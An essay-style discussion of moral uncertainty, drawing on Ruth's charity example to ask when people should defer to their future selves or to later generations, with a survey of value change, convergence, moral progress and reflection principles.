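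MacAskill and colleagues measure the value of moral information as the expected score with it minus the expected score without it. At a reliability of 0.8, that value is 8 − 6 = 2. If the scores are proportional to the money Ruth gives, she could lose up to a quarter of her savings getting the opinion and still have an expected score at least as high as without it, since three quarters of 8 is 6. Waiting until she is sixty-five brings a similar loss, because the animals alive now will be dead by then.

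### Updating and replacement

If Ruth leaves her savings in the account, the older Ruth will decide what to do with them, and Ruth can't hear her opinion first and then overrule it. Whether this amounts to listening or to deferring depends on how the older Ruth came to think as she does.

The older Ruth might have kept asking whether A or B was right, found strong arguments for B, and reached a credence of 0.73 in it. The two gifts would still have the same scores on each view, and only her credences would have changed. She would then be the younger Ruth with more evidence, so the younger Ruth can expect her to choose at least as well as she would herself.

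Or she might have joined a social circle that finds concern for animals embarrassing, and stopped caring about them. Then her target has changed, because she now chooses by a new set of scores instead of the scores on A and B weighted by how likely each view is. Good's theorem doesn't apply, since it requires the scores to stay fixed. Schwarz makes this assumption explicit in his version of the proof, where the agent's basic desires don't change between the two choices. The argument for goal preservation applies instead, and the new target can't be an improvement by Ruth's present standard.

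Both women give to malaria prevention, and a stranger might not be able to tell them apart. They differ in whether the change depended on which view was right. If Ruth's social circle would have turned her towards B whichever view was right, her gift is right only if B is, and the expected score is 4. If drift is equally likely to take her to either charity, the expected score is 5.

In practice, Ruth will be unsure whether her older self will have learned or drifted. Say that with probability d the older Ruth has drifted and is equally likely to choose either charity, and that otherwise she has learned and has a reliability of 0.8. Leaving her the money is then worth 8 − 3d, which beats giving now as long as d is below two thirds. Suppose instead that drift would make her buy a yacht, which scores 0 on both views. Leaving her the money is then worth 8(1 − d), and Ruth should give it away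 now if she thinks d is above a quarter.

Skyrms states a condition for regarding a coming change in one's beliefs as learning. Ruth, for example, is now 40% confident in B. To meet the condition, she must now think B 73% likely on the supposition that she will become 73% confident in it. She would meet it if she expected to reach that confidence by weighing good evidence. If she expected her new friends to cause the change, supposing it would leave her credence at 40%. Skyrms also describes a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has no reason to want the experiment done. The condition distinguishes the changes a person can now see as learning, but it doesn't settle whether she ought to defer to her later self.

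If Ruth expects only to learn, her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. With a reliability of 0.8, the successor has a 56% chance of picking A, which would raise her credence in A to 0.86, and a 44% chance of picking B, which would lower it to 0.27. The average is 0.6, where she started. So someone who expects only to learn can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. Suppose figures on how often people abandon such causes lead Ruth to expect her credence in A to fall to 0.4 on average. If she thinks those people found something out, she should lower her credence now. Otherwise, she is forecasting at least some drift.

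### Comparing scores between views

Ruth's example gave the right gift 10 points on both views, but she needs some reason to think that a point on one view equals a point on the other. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) show how much can depend on this. Axiology is the ranking of outcomes as better or worse. They compare four people with an average well-being of 50 and sixteen people with an average of 25. On the Average View, which goes by average well-being, the small population is better by 25. On the Total View, which adds up everyone's well-being, the large one is better by 200. Someone who gives each view a credence of one half should apparently prefer the large population. But multiplying the Average View's values by a million, to 50 million and 25 million, would leave its ranking of outcomes unchanged, and the same person should then prefer the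 small population.

MacAskill and colleagues give an example closer to Ruth's. On a crude version of ordinary morality, a unit of human welfare counts for 10,000 and a unit of animal welfare for 1. A person can make the two equal by raising the animal's unit to 10,000 or by lowering the human's to 1. Suppose a man is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal, which score 99 and 10 on ordinary morality. If equality means raising the animal's unit, the scores become −9,900 and 10. If it means lowering the human's, they become −0.99 and 0.001. With a credence of only 10% in equality, the expected scores for chicken and the vegetarian meal are about −901 and 10 in the first case, and about 89 and 9 in the second. He therefore can't tell whether his doubt should change his diet until he knows which version of equality he gives that credence to.

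One reply is to look for common ground. Ruth's two views may agree about how bad it is for a child to die of malaria, in which case she can measure everything else against that. This won't help someone torn between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics if the two have no such unit in common. MacAskill and colleagues treat the two ways of making animals equal as different moral views on a single scale of choiceworthiness, and each view can have its own credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that nobody could have evidence for one view over another if both rank all options the same way. It also describes proposals to give each view an equal say, for example by making the gap between the best and worst options the same on every view, as Ruth's 10 and 0 do. But if she resets the scale for each new choice, she may make a series of choices that is worse on every view than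 another series she could have made.

None of these replies is fully satisfactory, but Ruth can learn without them. Suppose she stops comparing scores and just follows her most probable view. She would give to the animals today, but would switch to malaria prevention if a successor with a reliability of 0.8 picked B. Relying on that successor would raise her overall chance of acting on the right view from 0.6 to 0.8. Without comparable scores, though, she couldn't work out how much of her savings that improvement was worth.

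### Views with enormous stakes

Even when moral views share a common scale, one view can determine the decision because much more is at stake on it. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering. In their example, the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. On a view that counts only people who already exist, this is a small loss. On the Total View it is a gain, since humanity might last another million years with seven billion people in each century. With these figures, the gain is 99 times as large as the loss. An agent that maximises expected value should therefore make the sacrifice even if its credence in the Total View is little more than 1% of its credence in the other view.

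This could be a reason to reject expected scores. Greaves and Ord agree that nobody should act on a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is very good, or hand a wallet to a mugger who promises unlimited rewards from secret powers. But they also point out that people sensibly insure their homes against fires that will almost certainly never happen. They judge the extinction case to be more like insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View, and few people find what it implies about extinction repugnant. They are less confident about cases in which an arbitrarily small credence would be enough.

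Overpowering also affects how far an agent should defer. Suppose the right gift scores 10 if A is right but 1,000 if B is right. Ruth should then give to malaria prevention, which has an expected score of 400, against 6 for the animals. Doing whatever a successor picks has an expected score of 406r, so she should defer only if r is above about 0.985. Hearing what a successor with a reliability of 0.8 would pick won't change her choice. If it picks A, her credence in B falls to 0.14, but the expected score is still about 143 for malaria prevention and about 9 for the animals. A morally uncertain agent with some credence in a view on which the stakes are enormous may therefore have as strong a reason to keep control as an agent that is certain of its values.

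### If values are only what one cares about

In the model, Ruth has to estimate how likely it is that A is right. On the present-values view, her values are what she now cares about, so there may seem to be nothing to estimate.

*Value uncertainty* lists several things that such a person could still be unsure of. Ruth may not know what she cares about now, since different sets of values could explain how she has behaved. She may not know what she would care about if she were better informed, or after an ideal process of reflection. In each case there is a fact about Ruth that she could be wrong about, and a successor who knew her well could provide evidence of it. On the ideal-reflection view, what she would care about after that process also determines what has value for her. She may also be unsure what she will care about at sixty-five, but her values at that age aren't a standard by which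 her present ones could be wrong. Finding out what they will be might give her a reason to spend the money sooner, but it would teach her nothing else about what to do with it.

The difficulty is greater for noncognitivists, who think that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. It is hard to see what a credence of 0.6 in such a sentence would be. *Value uncertainty* notes that Sepielli thinks noncognitivists can make sense of moral uncertainty, while Bykvist and Olson argue against him. It also quotes MacAskill, who avoids the dispute by replying that someone who thinks there are no moral facts shouldn't be certain of that, and that if there are some, a great deal may depend on finding out.

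MacAskill's reply is strongest against a person who thinks that nothing matters. On that view every option is equally good, so her credence in it doesn't affect which option comes out best, even if, as Greaves and Ord note, that credence is 0.999. But on the present-values view, options that serve what a person cares about now are better than others, so her credence in that view counts in favour of protecting her present values.

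Ruth may also have misdescribed herself. *Value uncertainty* describes Dana, who wants to maximise welfare and also to respect people's rights absolutely. Dana values both, so she isn't unsure which of them she values. If Ruth is like Dana, her 0.6 and 0.4 measure how much she cares about the animals and about the children, not how likely either view is to be right. She then can't use Bayes' rule to update these numbers when a successor picks B. A successor who cares only about the children has dropped the larger part of what Ruth cares about, and more evidence about which view is right couldn't make up for that, because she was never in doubt about which view is right.

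## Whether successors' values are evidence of what is valuable

Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.4 in view B, on which an animal's pain matters far less than similar pain in a person. She then learns that nearly everyone in her grandchildren's generation will hold B. Whether this should raise her credence depends on what she thinks it means for B to be right, and on why that generation will come to believe it.

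An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If her grandchildren's generation would be just as likely to hold B whether it was right or wrong, Ruth can learn nothing about B from their agreement, even if they are unanimous.

Agreement among many successors may also add little evidence if they didn't form their values independently. Suppose one successor with a reliability of 0.8 has already raised Ruth's credence in B to 0.73. A second, equally reliable successor would raise it to 0.91 if they reached B independently, but her credence should stay at 0.73 if they merely copied the first. A billion people who learned their morals from the same schools and films may therefore provide only as much evidence as a few people who reached their views independently.

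### What disagreement shows on each view of value

If moral realism is true, how much a hen's pain matters doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The grandchildren's opinion is evidence of how much it matters if they would probably have judged differently had the fact been different. Danaher points out in *Axiological Futurism* that even people who believe in timeless moral truths should expect attitudes towards those truths to change, and that such changes can lead away from the truth as well as towards it. So under realism, her successors' values could be evidence for Ruth, but realism doesn't give her a reason to think their judgement is reliable.

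Even if successors are good judges of what is valuable, it may be hard to learn this from their behaviour. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses a dispute about moral motivation that explains why. Internalists think that anyone who believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat more averse to stealing, while externalists think a person could sincerely believe it and be no less inclined to steal. If the externalists are right, Ruth can't infer her grandchildren's moral beliefs from what they eat, since they may accept that animals matter and eat chicken anyway. If the internalists are right, people may avoid learning moral facts that would move them to act against their own interests, so her grandchildren might hold B only because they never examined it. In both cases she would learn more from their arguments than from their behaviour.

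Forethought also thinks that, if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird. So Ruth shouldn't dismiss a successor's values just because she finds them repellent. But their strangeness isn't evidence for them either, since surely far more strange moral views are false than true.

On the ideal-reflection view, Ruth's question is whether she herself would accept B after learning more and thinking better. Her grandchildren's opinion is evidence only to the extent that they resemble the woman she would then be. Suppose her granddaughter starts out with Ruth's concern for animals, cares about consistency as Ruth does, and gives up the concern after studying hens' brains. Ruth then has good reason to expect that she would have done the same. A granddaughter who never had the concern, or who thinks tradition should outweigh argument, is much weaker evidence,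 however carefully she reflects. An alien's acceptance of B would be almost no evidence about Ruth's idealised values, though the alien might still give her an argument she could try out on herself.

It may be unclear, however, which idealised Ruth the successor has to resemble. Forethought lists some of the choices Ruth would face in any process of reflection: how to resolve conflicts among her preferences, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simplicity, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far from her present views to let the process take her. Some choices might lead her to A and others to B. Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), describes the ideal-reflection view as something like his best guess about metaethics, but worries that it is circular and indeterminate. He doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard of value without strong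 empirical assumptions. If Ruth could equally well have reflected in several ways, a granddaughter who reaches B by one of them shows only that this way of reflecting leads to B.

On the simplest form of the present-values view, one outcome is better than another if and only if Ruth now prefers it. Forethought notes that future society could become more accurate about what is valuable only by moving towards her current preferences. It couldn't do this for everyone, because people's preferences conflict. For instance, each person wants to avoid starving much more than they want people in general to avoid it. On this view, if Ruth's grandchildren hold B, their disagreement with her is no evidence about whether her values are mistaken. They may still know facts that matter to her, such as how much hens feel.

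### Caring about the animals and caring about the good

Even if excellent evidence makes Ruth almost certain that B is right, it isn't obvious that she will, or should, take her savings away from the animals. Forethought uses a philosophical distinction between two ways of wanting to do good. A person motivated *de re* cares about particular things she believes to be good, and would go on caring about them if she learned that something else was better. A person motivated *de dicto* cares about whatever is good, and would change what she does if she turned out to be wrong about what that is.

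The distinction matters because Ruth's successors could make two different discoveries about hens. They might find that hens feel very little pain. This would matter to her even if she cares only *de re*, because she wanted the hens not to suffer. Or they might find that hens suffer just as much as she thought, but that their suffering is less important. If Ruth cares only about the hens, she has no reason to act on that second discovery, but if she cares only about doing what is best, she should move all her money to malaria prevention. Most people probably have some of each motive and would move part of their money.

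Accepting a metaethical view doesn't determine which motive a person has. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. Few people would spend the money on something else for that reason, and someone could still buy the present while believing that the conclusion of that reflection would be correct.

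The philosopher Agnes Callard describes the same gap in *Can We Change Values?*, a conversation with Hanson on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting. She believes that square dancing is valuable and is glad it exists, but has no interest in it. In her account, to value something, a person must both believe it is valuable and be disposed to form desires about it. Successors could therefore convince Ruth that something is valuable without making her interested in it.

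Forethought suspects that few people care much about the good *de dicto*. Many would find reflecting on it senseless, expect their views to survive any amount of reflection, or regard the person they would become as undesirably alien. Others would accept only limited reflection. They might consult an AI adviser as politicians consult advisers who share their outlook, asking how to carry out their programme rather than whether it is mistaken. Even a sound argument might not persuade them in the time available. Forethought compares the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

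If this is right, it also affects how strongly successors' values count as evidence. People who care only about the things they grew up caring about have little reason to look for mistakes in their own values. If Ruth's grandchildren are like that, they may hold B only because they have never tested it. She should give more weight to a grandchild who wanted to know whether B was right and would have dropped it if it had turned out to be wrong.

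### Argument, selection and manipulation

In *Premise one: Values are malleable* (2023), part of a series on the "Value Change Problem" of how AI might affect people's values, the philosopher Nora Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change. In replacement, a new value displaces an old one on the same issue, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a person adds a value without losing any, for instance by coming to value compassion as well as courage. In refinement, a person works out an existing value in more detail, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think that it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Replacement is the clearest case of disagreement. By contrast, if Ruth's grandchildren develop values about things she has never considered, she may have no opinion for them to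 contradict.

Ammann's main argument that values are malleable is that people don't start life with a complete picture of everything they might encounter, so their values have to change for them to take a stand on new situations. An opponent could reply that the later values were already latent in the earlier ones. Ammann answers with the example of a child who thinks all violence is atrocious. The child might become a pacifist, or might decide that a state with a monopoly on force is the best way to keep violence down. If both outcomes were possible, the child's early attitude didn't determine the later one.

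Another objection is that only instrumental values change, much as Grace suggested to Hanson. Someone who learns to love poetry may just have found another source of pleasure. Ammann can accept that some values are more deeply rooted than others and change less often. Her claim conflicts only with the stronger view that fundamental values never change.

Malleability makes it harder to use successors' values as evidence. For Ammann, a change of values is genuine only if it could have gone differently. Suppose the child became a pacifist because of an inspiring teacher, and would have favoured a strong police force with a different teacher. Then neither outcome is evidence about which view is right. How much Ruth can learn from a change depends on why it went one way rather than another.

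Ammann also thinks that only some changes of values are legitimate. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, a later essay in the series, she says that a change is illegitimate when people lack the ability to determine it for themselves and correct its course, or when something significantly impedes that ability. One can test these criteria by imagining three ways B might win.

Suppose Ruth comes to accept B through argument and experience. She spends a winter working on a chicken farm, reads about hens' nervous systems and argues with a friend who accepts B. The change is legitimate because she chose to do all this and could have stopped whenever she liked. It is also reasonably good evidence for B, because she would probably have kept her old view if the hens had shown more signs of suffering or her friend's arguments had been worse.

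Other experiences are harder to classify. Ammann discusses Paul's work on "transformative experiences", such as having a child, which can change people's values in ways they couldn't have imagined beforehand. A new mother who starts to care much more about children with malaria may have discovered how much they matter, or may be feeling the effects of hormones. Ammann also draws on Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person pursues something whose value she only partly grasps, such as fine cooking, to learn to appreciate it. This change seems legitimate because the aspirant directs it herself, but someone who works hard at loving fine cooking will quite possibly succeed whether or not the cooking deserves the effort.

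**Selection.** Suppose half of all families hold A and have two children each, the other half hold B and have three, and children always marry within their own group and keep their parents' view. After five generations, 88% of people will hold B, although nobody has changed their mind. The change doesn't violate Ammann's criteria, because no one has interfered with anybody's values. But Ruth could learn nothing about whether B is true from its spread, since B would have spread just as far if it were false.

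Forethought describes a more realistic kind of selection. People who care about the distant future as much as the present are likely to save more, and perhaps to have more children, so people with their values could eventually control most of the world's wealth. Altruists may be common among them, but a patient person can also be selfish or follow a mistaken ideology, and Forethought adds that giving the future less weight might even be right. It also worries about ideas so catchy that most people who consider them adopt them and then cannot give them up.

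**Manipulation.** Ammann's present-day example is the recommender system, the software that chooses what to show people online. Suppose one shows Ruth more and more clips that mock animal activists, because they keep her watching. A year later she finds concern for hens ridiculous. She never set out to change and didn't notice the change in time to stop it, so it fails both of Ammann's criteria. It also gives no evidence of what is valuable, because the system would have led her towards whichever view kept her watching.

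An illegitimate change can be good evidence, though. Suppose a friend who has studied the question for decades concludes that A is right, and secretly puts a drug in Ruth's food that makes her feel more for hens. Ruth would be right to be furious, but if her friend is a reliable judge, her new attitude is probably correct. Ammann's criteria work well for identifying changes that people can regard as their own, but whether a change is likely to be an improvement is a separate question, as the families who hold B also show.

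Upbringing doesn't fit easily into any of the three groups. A commenter on Rini's essay asked whether teaching moral philosophy counts as interfering with the future of morality. Rini replied that such effects are comparatively small, that people have already accepted them, and that some are unavoidable because children have to be educated somehow. She expects new technologies to be more effective. For example, genetic changes might alter how the brain responds to chemicals that affect people's readiness to trust others or their preference for their own ethnic group. People changed in this way might recognize that we had biased their moral judgment and resent it, yet be unable to escape the bias. By Ammann's criteria, they would be worse off than pupils who can grow up and argue with their teachers, though the difference seems to be one of degree.

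### Acting on a forecast of moral change

Ruth may have to decide what to do about her grandchildren's values before they exist. Danaher calls the systematic study of how values might change "axiological futurism", and thinks it is useful whether or not people trust their present values. People who suspect that their values are mistaken can try to work out what progress would be and adopt better values early, while people who are sure that their values are right will want to protect them. He mentions that judges in some American constitutional cases have reasoned towards particular conclusions because they wanted to be on the "right side of history".

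A judge who reasons like this needs to predict what later generations will think and needs a reason to believe that they will be right. Danaher also acknowledges that such predictions can fulfil or defeat themselves. People who like the idea of a society without privacy can use the forecast to argue for changes in the law, and people who hate it can lobby against them. If judges rule in favour of a view because they expect it to win, their rulings may help it win. Later agreement would then result partly from the rulings, so it could hardly show that they were correct.

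*The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (Danaher and Hopster, 2022) identifies eight possible responses to the prospect of such changes, some concerning what to do and others what to believe. It does not argue that any of them is the right one, but finds that the appropriate response depends on judgements of certainty and uncertainty and on ethical and metaethical assumptions.

Ruth's options depend on how confidently she can predict her grandchildren's morals. If she is sure that their morals will differ from hers but has no idea how, she can't adopt their view in advance. She can at most hold her own views less firmly and perhaps leave some of her money uncommitted. If she is confident that they will accept B, she can try to work out why, and then either move towards B now or spend the money on animals while she still controls it. Her choice will depend partly on how sure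 she is that A is right.

Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, thinks that forecasters should confine themselves to realistic possibilities. These should have some positive support, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent, beyond not being ruled out by present knowledge. Even with this restriction, he finds moral change surprisingly open-ended. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s, and whether someone's parents were married has arguably lost all moral importance in England.

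Hopster suggests that people who want forecasts to guide moral decisions concentrate on realistic changes that would be especially harmful and worry less about exact probabilities. He takes this approach from recent debates in climate science. Most people agree on what counts as harm from rising seas, but Ruth would have to identify harmful changes in values by her present standard, which she suspects may be wrong. The advice is therefore more useful for protecting her values than for correcting them.

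### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

Successors' values would be much stronger evidence of what is valuable if everyone who reflected well ended up with the same values. *Convergence and Compromise* examines a demanding version of this idea, in which most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts apparently expected something like this, and thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing it about. Forethought thinks such convergence is unlikely.

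But there is also a reasonable case for expecting values to converge. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their disagreements turn out to be about facts. AI advisers could correct mistakes of fact and logic, and could show each person where millions of years of reflection might lead. People may also be directly aware that a good experience is good when they have it, in which case very different beings might come to agree by having the same experiences. Finally, humans may share a moral psychology. Hopster notes that Danaher appeals to moral foundations theory, on which human morality has five or six robust dimensions.

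Forethought replies that existing agreement is shallower than it looks. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on its value for different reasons. Someone who thinks a good life consists only of pleasure will favour better hospitals, and so will someone who thinks it consists only of getting what one wants. With far greater resources, the person who values pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which people have hardly any meaningful preferences to satisfy.

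People also have practical reasons to conform. Polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church until the US government put intense pressure on the church to end it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Ruth would be wrong to treat their agreement with other Americans as independent support for monogamy.

Forethought also thinks that moral reflection has barely begun. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles, a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Better advice wouldn't necessarily prevent moral views from diverging in this way, because people could choose differently trained advisers, and could reason without error from different starting points to different conclusions. Even classical utilitarians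 could disagree about the best kind of pleasure and how to produce it most efficiently. The five or six dimensions of moral foundations theory wouldn't settle that disagreement or determine how much weight each dimension should have.

Forethought illustrates the danger with a diagram of reflection as an at least partly random walk. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* takes an anti-realist's point of view, but its author can't see past changes of mind as random. The author attributes them to arguments and to appeals that fit stable, deeply held intuitions about universal moral judgements, and expects similar changes in future. This is a fair objection to the random walk, since a person can make progress by their own standards without any objective moral facts. But the direction comes from intuitions the person already had, so Ruth has a reason to listen to successors who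 share her intuitions, and much less reason to listen to those who don't.

Forethought thinks the middle position many people would settle for, that humans converge with each other but not with AI systems or aliens, is less plausible than it seems. Shared human preferences are too vague to bring everyone to exactly the same view, so convergence among humans would need another cause, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view or the nature of good experiences. Such a cause should influence aliens and AI systems too. If so, either a thoughtful alien's values are fairly good evidence for Ruth of what is valuable, or those of her own thoughtful grandchildren are poor evidence.

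The argument depends on the precision that Forethought requires. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, so small disagreements about value would lead to large losses. Ruth wants to know whether to give to animals or to malaria prevention, and rough agreement among reflective humans could be enough to answer that. The middle position may well be right about her question even if it fails as a guide to designing an ideal universe.

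Forethought nonetheless recommends acting mainly as if broad convergence were true, because people can achieve more if it is. Its example is someone with a billionth of the world's power. Without convergence, that person might spend a lifetime becoming a hundred times as powerful and improve the future by only about one part in a million of what total control would achieve. With broad convergence, Forethought thinks the same person could do more good than this without seeking power, for example by making survival slightly more likely. This is a reason to choose some projects over others, but it doesn't make convergence more probable, so Ruth can't use it as a reason to trust her successors' judgement.

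### Whether past reform shows progress

The most familiar reason to trust later generations is that past changes in values seem to have been improvements. Societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and changed how they treat women. In the World Values Survey, countries generally shift from traditional to secular values, and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression, as they grow richer. Perhaps we would do well to listen to the people of 2200, if the people of 1800 would have done well to listen to us.

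Forethought's main objection is that we are judging the past by values that the past produced. Whatever had happened, the people living afterwards would probably have preferred their own values to their ancestors' and seen history as moving towards them. A temperance campaigner from a century ago might look at America now and see a long decline. If her side had won, her descendants would presumably count the end of drinking as a great reform.

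Modern values can also be explained without anyone having discovered moral facts. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread through a historical accident, and that values might now be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Alternatively, liberal values may suit industrial economies, in which case they might not last once human labour has no economic value. They may also have spread because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform. *Predicting Future Morality*, a short post, finds plausible Hanson's view that moral attitudes follow circumstances more than argument, and gives the example of the sexual revolution that followed the contraceptive pill.

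Other explanations fit better with the idea of progress. Scientific American's *Our shifting moral landscape* discusses Steven Pinker and Peter Singer's suggestion that people have come to feel responsible for the well-being of others further and further from themselves. The article argues that this doesn't explain why people's concern widens, and gives more weight to Kwame Anthony Appiah's idea that moral views often shift when people meet new groups and their customs. Someone who gives up a prejudice after getting to know its victims has learned something from experience. But the article also notes that firm evidence about the causes is difficult to get, because moral change takes much longer than the periods psychologists usually study.

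How much progress there has been also depends on the standard used to judge it. Forethought considers how the last two centuries might look to a total utilitarian. If American women had continued to have at least four children on average, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Far more people are in prison now. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. Ruth could be troubled by the last figure without being a utilitarian. If view A is right, the century in which her society came to share so many of her other values may have been the worst in history for animals.

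Rini defends a more modest claim about progress, that the share of people worldwide with reliable material well-being and freedom of expression has grown since 1715, and that many more people can now realistically hope to change their society. One of her commenters objects to using percentages. He imagines a civilisation of a quadrillion planets that keeps order by destroying the worst one every year, which would be remarkably peaceful when measured per person. The objection is fair, but Rini's measure has an advantage over a list of modern opinions. People in 1715 also wanted enough to eat, so later generations didn't invent that part of her standard.

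Abolition is the hardest case for anyone who thinks moral progress is an illusion. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* treats it as an example of moral change and features the Quaker campaigner Benjamin Lay prominently. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticizes the book's account of abolition for omitting Toussaint Louverture, John Brown and Abraham Lincoln, and for crediting changing moral views with what revolution, war and payments to slave owners achieved. If this criticism is right, the near-universal rejection of slavery today is weaker evidence of moral progress than it seems, because the winners of a war can spread their values whether or not those values are correct.

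But the case against slavery never depended on how many people would later accept it. Danaher notes that people may always have contested, to some extent, the belief that slaves and women were morally inferior, and cites a passage in Aristotle's *Politics*. Slaves knew most about what slavery was like, and they rebelled. A thoughtful slave owner could have learned from them that slavery was wrong without predicting what his great-grandchildren would think. Ruth can't learn from the hens in the same way. Forethought points out that many past reforms happened because the people who suffered could protest and organise, and doubts that the same process will help animals or digital minds that people have designed never to complain.

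Forethought's examples of values that spread under pressure include both religious conversion by conquest and the adoption of democracy in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. If the envoy's country occupied Ruth's for three generations, her grandchildren might sincerely share its values and describe the occupation as the beginning of moral progress. They would probably say so whether its values were better or worse than Ruth's.

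## When approving later is a reason to accept a change now

The envoy could concede that praise from Ruth's grandchildren would be no evidence that his country's values are better, and still argue that she should want the occupation now because in thirty years she herself will be glad it happened. People often reason this way about smaller things. Someone who dreads the dentist goes because she expects to be glad afterwards that she went, and this seems sensible.

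A reflection principle is a rule that an agent's present beliefs or desires should match those it expects to have later. If such a rule holds for desires without exception, the envoy needs only an accurate forecast of what Ruth will want.

### Reflection for beliefs and for desires

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a principle for beliefs that he first proposed in 1984. In its simplest form, it is

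P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x

The condition is P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x, where P is a person's present credence and pₜ is her credence at a later time t. For example, on the supposition that she will be 80% confident of rain, she should be 80% confident of it now. Skyrms uses this condition to distinguish learning from other changes of belief, but van Fraassen requires it of anyone with coherent opinions.

The averaging that applied to Ruth when she expected only to learn is therefore also required. If a forecaster thinks the overnight data are equally likely to move his probability of rain to 80% or 20%, he should say 50% this evening. Van Fraassen imagines a forecaster who says 50% in the evening, although his procedures will give him less than 20% by morning whatever the data are. That forecaster has a reason to revise his procedures.

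A similar principle for desires comes from Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

The left side is how strongly a person desires X now, all things considered, and the right side is how strongly she expects to desire it later, on average. Suppose a newspaper will review a play tomorrow, and Ruth thinks the review is equally likely to make an evening at the theatre worth £40 or £20 to her. She should then value the evening at £30 today.

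Arntzenius also describes someone who violates the principle. She gets orange juice from a stall every morning. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change the order back. The merchant can collect 20 cents and give her the juice she would have had anyway. She might foresee this and refuse the first trade, but Arntzenius still finds the foreseeable reversal "deeply worrying".

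Van Fraassen's example is a boy called Pierino, who thinks one toy block is worth three marbles and knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He would sell three marbles for one block now, buy them back for nine blocks next year, and end up eight blocks poorer. Van Fraassen no longer relies on such arguments, though he thinks they help to show what is at stake.

Pierino's loss shows a conflict between his two valuations, but it doesn't show which he should change. He would be just as safe keeping his present ratio for life as adopting next year's ratio today. So even if Ruth should be worried about a foreseen reversal in her values, she could respond by trying to prevent it.

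Arntzenius needs only the weaker principle that new evidence alone should not produce a foreseeable shift in a person's desires. To support it, he imagines a friend who starts with your beliefs and utilities, then learns something he isn't allowed to tell you and can only advise you what to do. Surely you should take the friend's advice, and for the same reason you should take the advice of a later self who differs from you only in having learned more. This is a good argument for deference, but it assumes that you and your adviser want the same things.

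### Ulysses and the failure of reflection for beliefs

As Ulysses approaches the Sirens, he believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous. He also believes that once he hears their song, he will think the rocks lead to peace and happiness. If he followed the reflection principle, he would steer for the rocks now. Instead, he has himself tied to the mast, which looks like the rational choice.

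One of van Fraassen's two defenses of the principle is that it doesn't apply to a time when a person will be dead, because she will have no opinions then. He extends this to some kinds of disability. A man who repeats what a torturer or hypnotist has made him say isn't expressing an opinion of his own, however sincere he sounds. Van Fraassen admits that other cases are harder to classify, such as a man who is confident he can drive home after drinking heavily at dinner.

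The second defence appeals to integrity. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who isn't a materialist but discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks that the scientist, now that he knows about the danger, should commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons, instead of predicting that he will become a materialist. If the deficiency turns out to be too strong for him to resist, the first defence applies.

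Both defences rely on the person's present standards. Ulysses has to decide now whether he will be reasoning or merely enchanted when he hears the song, and he can't settle that by applying the principle. Before Ruth could use her opinions at sixty-five as a guide, she would likewise have to judge whether she will have thought well by then.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, accepts that the principle fails for people who have reason to doubt their future judgement, and collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% confident that you can fly by flapping your arms. In another, you are eating spaghetti and expect to forget this evening's dinner. You will remember only that you have spaghetti one evening in ten, and so be 10% confident that you had it tonight. You shouldn't lower your confidence to 10% now, while you are looking at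 the plate.

Briggs's qualified principle requires a person to follow her later credence only if she is certain of two things. The evidence she gets must be true, and she must respond to it by Bayes' rule, starting from her present credences. Hardly anyone can be certain of both, so Briggs adds a correction for everyone else:

P(A | pₜ(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects her later credence to exceed what true evidence, properly weighed, would support. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed. He is so persuasive that if he says heads, you will be certain of it. There is a 10% chance that he is guessing, and he guesses wrongly half the time, so D is 0.05. Supposing that you will become certain of heads, you should now be 95% confident of it. With the drug, D equals the whole increase in your credence, because taking the drug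 gives you no evidence about whether you can fly.

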